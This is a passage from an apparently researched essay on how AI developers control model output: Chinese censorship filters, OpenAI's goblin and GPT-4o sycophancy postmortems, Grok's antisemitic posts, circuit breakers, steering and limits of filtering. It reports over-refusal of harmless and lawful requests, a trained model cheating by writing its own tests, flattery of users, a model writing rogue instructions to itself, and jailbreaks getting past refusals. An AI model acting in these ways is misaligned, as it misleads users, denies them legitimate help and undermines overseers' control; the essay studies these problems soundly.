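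DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Its role in the keyword rules is unknown, but it can't have originated the figure of 10,000, which was already in the 2024 document, where DeepSeek is not listed as a drafter. DeepSeek must have known about safety fine-tuning and tests of unfiltered output, since the standard calls for both. In a note to the Standardization Administration of China's text, its translators at Georgetown University say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the rapid release of new models.

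### What five services blocked in March 2025

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues provide the best measurements of the filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put each version to five services five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. The new standard did not yet exist, so the providers were working under the 2024 document.

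The researchers decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the page. When they asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping. The page showed only a content security warning, which means something outside the model had removed the answer.

The table counts questions that a service blocked in at least one run.

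| Service | Company | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a user's question at the input stage once, it did so in all five runs. Baidu-Chat almost never blocked at this stage but often intervened during or after its web search. Consistency alone doesn't prove that a service uses a word list, because a trained classifier also tends to produce the same result for the same text. The differences between languages are more suggestive. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. A filter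 that classified questions well by meaning should treat a question and its translation alike, so separate word lists are a likely explanation, although a classifier with uneven training could produce the same pattern.

Four of the services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese. "May 35th" is a coded reference to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The filters' maintainers evidently keep up with the indirect ways people refer to banned subjects, which they need to know to write a good word list.

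Blocks on the model's answer were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in every run. The model words its answer differently each time, so the filter checks different text. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" fairly reliably, because a correct answer contains Xi's name. For DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the model had usually written most of its reply before the filter stopped it.

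The researchers also recorded 57 trained refusals. DeepSeek accounted for 36 of these, compared with 230 blocks by its filters. No question drew a trained refusal in all five runs, and the average was three. Qwen was just as inconsistent when asked in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister. It called this a normal rotation of officials in one run and repeated the reports of his dismissal in the other four. Ablove and colleagues conclude that providers add filters because training alone cannot yet satisfy strictly enforced law. They describe this part of their evidence as anecdotal, and it is more limited than the rest.

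### Censorship in the weights

Other researchers have found much more reliable censorship in models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the company's filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. On these prompts R1 skipped its reasoning and either gave a stock statement favourable to China (97% of cases) or refused.

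Naseh and colleagues then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86 of them, although only two thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward. These rates are far higher than the three times in five that Ablove and colleagues found, probably because the DeepSeek service they tested ran a different model, V3. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 prompts, it censored about 13%. They had chosen those prompts because R1 censored them, which makes any other model look less censored, but the gap is still very large. Ablove and colleagues had measured a lightly censored model, so their results don't show how reliable trained censorship can become.

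Training a model to censor a topic takes little effort. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 30 censored answers about Taiwan mixed with 1,000 ordinary training examples. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on maths and science tests changed little. With only ten censored examples, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence. But the censorship spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model also began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Limiting the effect to the intended topic was therefore harder than producing it, which matters to a provider whose model should refuse no more than 5% of permitted questions.

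Outsiders have found an internal representation connected with this behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model from Meta. They used a crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of internal features for two models, and reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. In Qwen's part they found a feature they called "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. The same adjustments had almost no effect on Llama.

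Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is weak confirmation. They don't say whether the feature came from deliberate training or from the data. Still, if two outsiders could find and adjust it using the published weights, Alibaba could presumably have done the same.

More recent models also censor, though it is often hard to tell which layer is responsible. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set abroad. A word list alone could produce that gap, since the requests differed almost only in names and the researchers counted a provider's block as a refusal. But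 Kimi, for example, gave advice on a petition in a Canadian city, and when the cities were Chinese, it steered the user towards official channels in its own words, which looks like a result of training.

The same models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task correctly classified 95.2% of the criticism as not organising anyone. Their developers could therefore have used the models to separate criticism from organising. They may have chosen broader refusals out of caution about the law, or the training may have caused more refusals than they intended, as it did in the Taiwan experiment.

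*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on claims critical of China than on harmless ones. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before the model could answer, which can account for at most 27.5 points of the gap. More than half of the gap must therefore have another cause, most likely the model's training.

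### Unreliable models or a rule to satisfy?

If training can censor this thoroughly, a cynic might say that providers keep their filters only because the rules require them. R1 seems to support this. Its weights censored 99.6% of the 10,030 prompts in Chinese translation, which leaves little for a filter to catch. Yet *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of R1 through DeepSeek's own servers, found that some sensitive prompts returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

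There is also some evidence that the law changed what companies did. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10% of the questions, while three other Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. ChatGLM was the only one of the four whose tested version predated the Interim Measures. But it also came out of a university, which might explain its low refusal rate just as well.

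But under the same law, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 questions and Doubao blocked 14, so the wish to satisfy a rule doesn't explain how much the services blocked. A company that only wanted to show an assessor that it had a filter could have blocked as few as Doubao did. The blocks on answers also had a practical effect, since they stopped text that the model was already writing.

The penalties make a filter worth having even when it adds little. A chatbot company that the state can close has far more to fear from a forbidden answer than from a needless block. The spam-filtering rule of weighing errors by their harm applies here too, except that the worse error is now letting something through. If a forbidden answer is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the company should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden.

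A company that follows this rule will block many harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. These refusals were rare, 18 in 23,736 attempts across eight Chinese models. But the three DeepSeek models probably share a filter, since they refused exactly the same questions and the study reached all of them through DeepSeek's own servers.

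Ablove and colleagues are therefore right that a provider under strict law needs more than trained refusals, but this is due more to the consequences of a single failure than to any fixed limit on what training can do. The regulators seem to have reasoned the same way when they asked for filters and accepted a model that fails one test question in ten.

A word list is therefore weaker evidence for the critics' inference in China than anywhere else. If nearly all registered services use keyword filters, whether or not their developers understand their models, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and an observer should hardly change their mind. An observer can learn more by comparing a company's service with the same model running on someone else's computer. DeepSeek's R1 censored itself on most sensitive topics, and the company still kept a filter in front of it.

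## Three postmortems: OpenAI's goblins, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok

Companies have said little about their word lists, so outsiders have mostly had to guess the reasons for them. Three other episodes, two at OpenAI and one at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, are better documented because the developer later published what had gone wrong and what it did about it. None centers on a keyword filter, and the fixes were mainly changes to a system prompt. But an instruction in a system prompt, like a word list, steers a model's output without changing the model itself. It takes minutes to write, and people who come across either often suspect that the developer is hiding a fault it can't repair.

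### A reward for sounding nerdy

In late April 2026, people reading the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed an odd rule that appeared twice in the instructions for a new model, GPT-5.5. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces the rule, which told the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

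OpenAI knew a good deal about the problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its own account, traces it to November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

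GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures far more often, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), shows a 3,881% increase under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or roughly fortyfold. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying the habit from one model to the next.

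In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that had neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing either word. Those answers may have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, rather than because of the words themselves, but training would have made the words more common either way.

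OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the favoured answers mention goblins.
3. The model therefore mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
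5. The model becomes readier to mention goblins in general, and the next round starts from a higher level.

Suppose the reward doubles the share of answers that mention goblins in each round, and reused answers carry that share into the next round. With these invented figures, a share of 0.1% grows to 3.2% in five rounds. Removing the reward stops the doubling, but the goblins already in the examples remain. OpenAI found many of them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

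OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so the training fix also relied partly on a word filter. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tried the model in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added the instruction. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when it identified the reward as the cause, but it had probably done so by the time it wrote the instruction.

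### Knowing the training without knowing the network

OpenAI says its investigators counted words, compared scores and searched training data, and doesn't mention reading activations. They found which rewards and examples had produced the behaviour, so they understood its source in training without knowing how the model represents goblins internally.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same habit by measuring models' activations. They trained copies of two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Then they checked how often the behaviour appeared under other prompts. Before the training, they had measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their values with no added system prompt. The further a prompt moved them, the more the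 new behaviour was later confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger.

They also replaced the activations at one layer of trained models with those of the untrained model, to see when this weakened the habit. Habits that had spread widely depended more on the activations at the few tokens that open every reply, whatever the system prompt, while those that had not spread depended more on the activations at the system prompt.

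Zhao and colleagues used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as one of their 15 prompts. After a small model was trained to mention goblins under that sentence, it mentioned them 62 percentage points more often under it than under other prompts, so the habit had hardly spread. In ChatGPT, the habit did spread. OpenAI's reuse of old answers may explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training without a system prompt could make later habits spread more widely. The comparison is loose, though, because their models learned the habit by imitation and OpenAI's learned it from a reward.

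OpenAI could not have used any of these measurements to identify which reward to remove. Zhao and colleagues knew where their goblins came from because they had put them there. But their distance measure can forecast, before training, which prompts are likely to leak, which OpenAI's word counts could not do. They warn that it only ranks prompts and doesn't predict how far a given habit will spread. Such a forecast could still help OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how training in one situation changes behaviour in others.

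Even the remedy from this research works on the model's answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a penalty for changing what the model would write with no system prompt. In the smaller model, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty compares word probabilities, so applying it doesn't require reading the model's activations.

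### A fault with no word to search for

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI noticed its problem only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. It adds that most side effects of training, such as a drift in how confident a model sounds, will be harder to spot. This is a good argument, and GPT-4o's flattery had already provided an example a year earlier.

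On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these systems closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make serious life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. OpenAI had good reason to act quickly because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

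According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Willison compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old one included the instruction to "match the user’s vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

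OpenAI took longer to explain the fault than to remove it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, an explanation Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". Its longer account of 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

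OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and user test results were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

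Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI had not run the right tests, but doubts that this fully explains the problem. Adler asks what such tests would have found and whether the repair worked. The doubt is fair, because OpenAI went back to a version that it considered more balanced but had also released without a dedicated test for sycophancy.

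OpenAI has since tried to catch faults that can't be found by searching for a particular word. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect misbehaviour from users' responses to it. This method also relies on what people and models write, and it can find a fault only after the model has been released to the public.

### Grok and the disputed instructions

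On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the chatbot's instructions. According to the company's explanation, preserved on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

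To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three passages that xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI deleted the whole set of added instructions, then replayed simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior. It had also announced a more conventional surface control during the scandal. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, without explaining how.

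xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and reported that no other service using its models was affected. If so, the prompt clearly mattered. But other services don't ask a model to join arguments on X, so they wouldn't have tested it in the same way. The three passages don't ask for praise of Hitler either. By xAI's own account, they led Grok to "ignore its core values", which suggests that training had not fixed those values very firmly.

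In a post of 12 July, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better. He was blaming the model within about a day of xAI clearing it and blaming the prompt. Both explanations could be right if the lines added to the prompt brought out tendencies that training had left in place. Testing the same lines on a differently trained model would help to settle this, but xAI reported no such test.

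Critics found other gaps in xAI's explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI's list of outdated instructions omits that line. The historian Angus Johnston, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok and called the company's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The instruction to mirror other people's posts could not explain those, though the line about giving offence might.

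### Slow retraining or weak control?

The timing of each patch can now be set beside what the developer knew.

| Fault | Immediate response | When the developer knew the cause | What removed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | Instruction in Codex, by late April 2026 | Probably before it wrote the instruction | OpenAI reports no repair to GPT-5.5 itself; it changed the reward and data for later training |
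| Flattery in GPT-4o | New system prompt on the night of 27 April 2025 | Early assessment by 2 May, after the patch | Return to the previous model on 28 and 29 April |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Shutdown on 8 July 2025 | Within about four days, by xAI's account | Deletion of the added instructions, by xAI's account |

A prompt instruction is a poor guide to what its author knows. OpenAI probably understood the goblins when it added the new line to the Codex prompt, but could not yet fully explain the flattery when it added the one to GPT-4o's prompt. An outsider who saw only those lines could not have detected this difference.

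Speed is enough to explain both prompt patches. OpenAI could rewrite GPT-4o's prompt in an evening, whereas even going back to a finished model took a day. It could presumably have trained GPT-5.5 further to stop mentioning goblins. But the GPT-4o update had just shown that several well-meant changes to training can combine badly, and few companies would take that risk to remove a joke word from a coding tool, so even a developer with excellent control of its models would probably have added the same instruction to the prompt.

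However, a prompt is not a dependable substitute for retraining, which matters far more for a fault like Grok's than for goblins. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on coding problems with a loophole that let it write its own test and pass. The model learned to cheat, and a system prompt telling it not to made little difference. It cheated in 53.6% of its answers with that prompt and in 54.7% with a generic one. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who kept seeing goblins after the update meant to curb them.

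The argument that developers have weak control over their models rests on the faults, not the patches. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly" rewarded creature metaphors, and it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which its published principles discouraged. Someone who had never seen the Codex instruction could draw the same conclusion from the goblins alone. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He was arguing for slower development, so he had a reason to stress what OpenAI doesn't know, but this is still a damaging thing for a company to admit about its product.

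Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, thinks slowness and weak control are hard to separate. He told Northeastern Global News that companies commit a whole data centre to training for months, have little influence once it starts, and discover unwanted behaviour only afterwards, under pressure to release. GPT-5.5 fits this description, except that "little influence" is too strong, since OpenAI could track goblin mentions during training once it knew to look for them. Some of the delay was also a matter of priorities, because OpenAI had known since November that the word was spreading and had not thought it worth pursuing.

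The LessWrong essay dismisses the goblin fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That is accurate for GPT-5.5 in Codex but leaves out the changes to the reward and the data. A fair test of those changes would be to count how often models trained afterwards mention goblins, but OpenAI published its post too early to include such a count.

Outsiders can't check most of the claims in these postmortems. Only OpenAI has the rewards and datasets behind the 76.2% figure, and only xAI ran the ablations on Grok. All three accounts also followed public embarrassment, and companies choose which unexplained behaviors to write up. The goblin problem was a good one to publish because it was funny, harmless and solved. OpenAI's admissions about GPT-4o are more persuasive because they reflect worse on the company, particularly the admission that it overruled its own testers.

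In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a policy that should make such accounts less selective. According to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026), the company now intends to publish reports of misbehaviour soon after observing it, whether or not it has fully explained or mitigated it. The first batch covered six kinds of incident. In one kind, of which OpenAI counted 27 cases, an unreleased model doing long tasks in training wrote what amounted to rogue instructions to itself in the summaries it left for its own later use.

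## Circuit breakers and monitors that read a model's activations

OpenAI's account of its goblin problem doesn't mention reading the model's activations, but critics who ask why a developer settled for a word list usually have controls at that level in mind. Circuit breakers retrain a model so that its harmful answers become incoherent, and activation monitors check the model's activations as it runs and flag suspected problems. Building either mostly takes access to the model and many labelled examples, not a real understanding of the model, so having neither doesn't show that a developer is ignorant of how its model works.

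### Training a circuit breaker

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues noted that an attacker who gets past a model's trained refusal can still trigger the activations that lead to a harmful answer. They tried to disrupt those activations directly, whatever prompt had led to them.

Their method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers, and the retain set contains text the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. One of their two models, Llama-3-8B, already refused most harmful requests, so a harmful request would mostly have produced the activations of a refusal. For such models, they kept only the answers in the circuit breaker set and added examples of proper refusals to the retain set.

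The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy by adjusting a small set of added weights. Each step of training goes like this:

1. Both copies read a harmful answer, and the program records their activations, *h* in the frozen copy and *h*′ in the trained one.
2. The program computes the cosine of the angle between *h* and *h*′, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A positive cosine counts as a penalty.
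3. Both copies read a text from the retain set. Here the penalty is the distance between their activations, *r* and *r*′.
4. The program adds up the two penalties and changes the added weights slightly to reduce the total:

total = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *b* × |*r* − *r*′|

*b* starts at zero, so at first the program only disrupts. It then lowers *a* and raises *b* until they are equal at the end of training.

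Suppose the original model has just two activations, (3, 4), when it gives a harmful answer. If the trained copy produces (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the penalty is close to its maximum. If it produces (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and so is the penalty. The hope is that the model then produces a refusal or nonsense, because its activations no longer contain what the harmful answer depended on. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the activations towards one fixed random direction, but that training failed to converge.

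They tested the result with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which the training had used.

| Measure | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
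| Conversation benchmark (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The models were almost as capable as before, but Llama-3 refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. For comparison, a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one attack did slightly better on that attack (7.8% against 11.2%) but much worse on average (31.7%). Later evaluations were less favourable. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original robustness claims may be too high.

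For each harmful text, the program moves the activations away from those the original model computed for the same text. It doesn't look for a general "harm direction", and nobody has to work out what the activations mean. The developer does have to choose which layers to work on, and Zou and colleagues tuned their settings by trying them on sample attacks.

The method does rest on one conjecture, that different attacks lead the model through the same internal states on the way to the same harmful answer. Its success against unfamiliar attacks supports this. But protection also depended heavily on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category of harm, the model became safest in that category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to others better than training on cybercrime. Graham's spam filter depended on its examples in a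 similar way, because it learned about spam only from his mail.

A developer that uses circuit breakers has therefore shown that it can collect harmful text and run a training job. A developer that doesn't use them may lack access to the model's weights, may not want to annoy three times as many harmless users, or may have been put off by the later evaluations.

### Steering a model against asking it

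A developer can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Activation steering does this by adding a vector to the activations at some layer to push the answer towards a concept. The simplest way to get the vector is to average the activations for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. The developer seems to have found where the concept is in the model, so this looks like control based on understanding.

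Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simply asking. They took 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and had each method work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score combines these three marks, *x*, *y* and *z*, as a harmonic mean:

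score = 3 / (1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*), or 0 if any mark is 0

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the bridge scores 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a passage. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. One of the methods, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of internal features from unlabelled activations, and a language model then writes a label for each feature.

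| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Best steering method (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing one. Evidently, knowing which activations accompany a concept is not enough to control it. Hase and colleagues found something similar when they tried to edit facts where tracing had located them.

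The word-count classifier, a close relative of the 1998 spam filter by Sahami and colleagues, easily beat the sparse autoencoder without using any activations. Wu and colleagues point out that it exploits regularities in text written by language models, as all the test passages were, so it might do worse on human writing.

Steering has improved since. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, substantially narrowed the gap with prompting by changing how they trained the vectors. When used to suppress a concept, their method also withstood jailbreaks that defeated an instruction in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed the sparse autoencoder's poor results partly to bad labels. With better labels, its features steered nearly as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the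 comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. They also describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it is much use in a product.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. The prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate this uneven pattern. When it acted on every layer, it beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to prompting's 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. Versions that acted on a single layer did not beat prompting.

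AxBench checks only whether steering damages fluency and relevance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, and also checked knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No form of activation steering had a stronger effect than prompting on either of the two Gemma models without also doing more harm elsewhere.

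Results also vary with the task. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that prompting was still ahead on AxBench, but their steering method did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion. On Gemma, their method scored 92.2 out of 100 for answers that were both true and informative. Prompting scored 71.9, below the 79.5 the model scored with no intervention.

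Xenos and colleagues also showed that a developer may know little about its own steering vector. In one set of examples they built, about 90% of the texts came from a single group of topics. A vector made by a standard averaging method pointed largely towards the topic (cosine 0.849), and its score fell by 46%. Their new method removed most of the contamination without being given the topic. A developer using the standard vector would have believed that it was steering towards the intended concept.

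These results give OpenAI another reason, besides speed, for putting its goblin instruction in the system prompt, though the experiments used small models and mostly tested ways to make a concept appear rather than suppress it. The suppression result favours steering when users are trying to get round an instruction, but hardly anyone was trying to make Codex mention goblins more.

### When no outside filter can work

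A company that rents its model through a cloud service usually can't steer it or retrain it with circuit breakers, so it has to filter text. Such companies have particular reason to worry about a theorem by Ball and colleagues. They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

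Variety matters because a filter could otherwise keep a list of the permitted prompts and reject everything else. The gap in speed is realistic. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the work, that the largest Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has around 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots. The filter may query the model during training but has no access to the model's weights. Besides secure time-lock puzzles, the conference version assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A companion theorem covers filters on the model's answers and holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, provided the harm is hard to judge from the text.

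Several results from autumn 2026 overturned beliefs about which problems are hard, but they don't seem to affect these assumptions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Ball and colleagues do not assume it, and an algorithm can refute it and still be too slow to be practical. For example, an algorithm that took 2 to the power √*n* steps for *n* variables would refute the hypothesis, but would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, for 10,000 variables. A proof that P equals NP would be far more serious, because it would mean that one-way functions cannot exist. But *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026) describes that question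 as still open.

The cryptographic results come closer to undermining the assumption. The oldest time-lock puzzle, like RSA encryption, relies on the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that number can skip the work. In November, Google DeepMind announced AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, according to Digg, but a puzzle can use a longer number. Later that month, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the algorithm does not break the American encryption standards based on such problems. Researchers have proposed time-lock puzzles based on various hard problems, so losing one kind would not refute the assumption.

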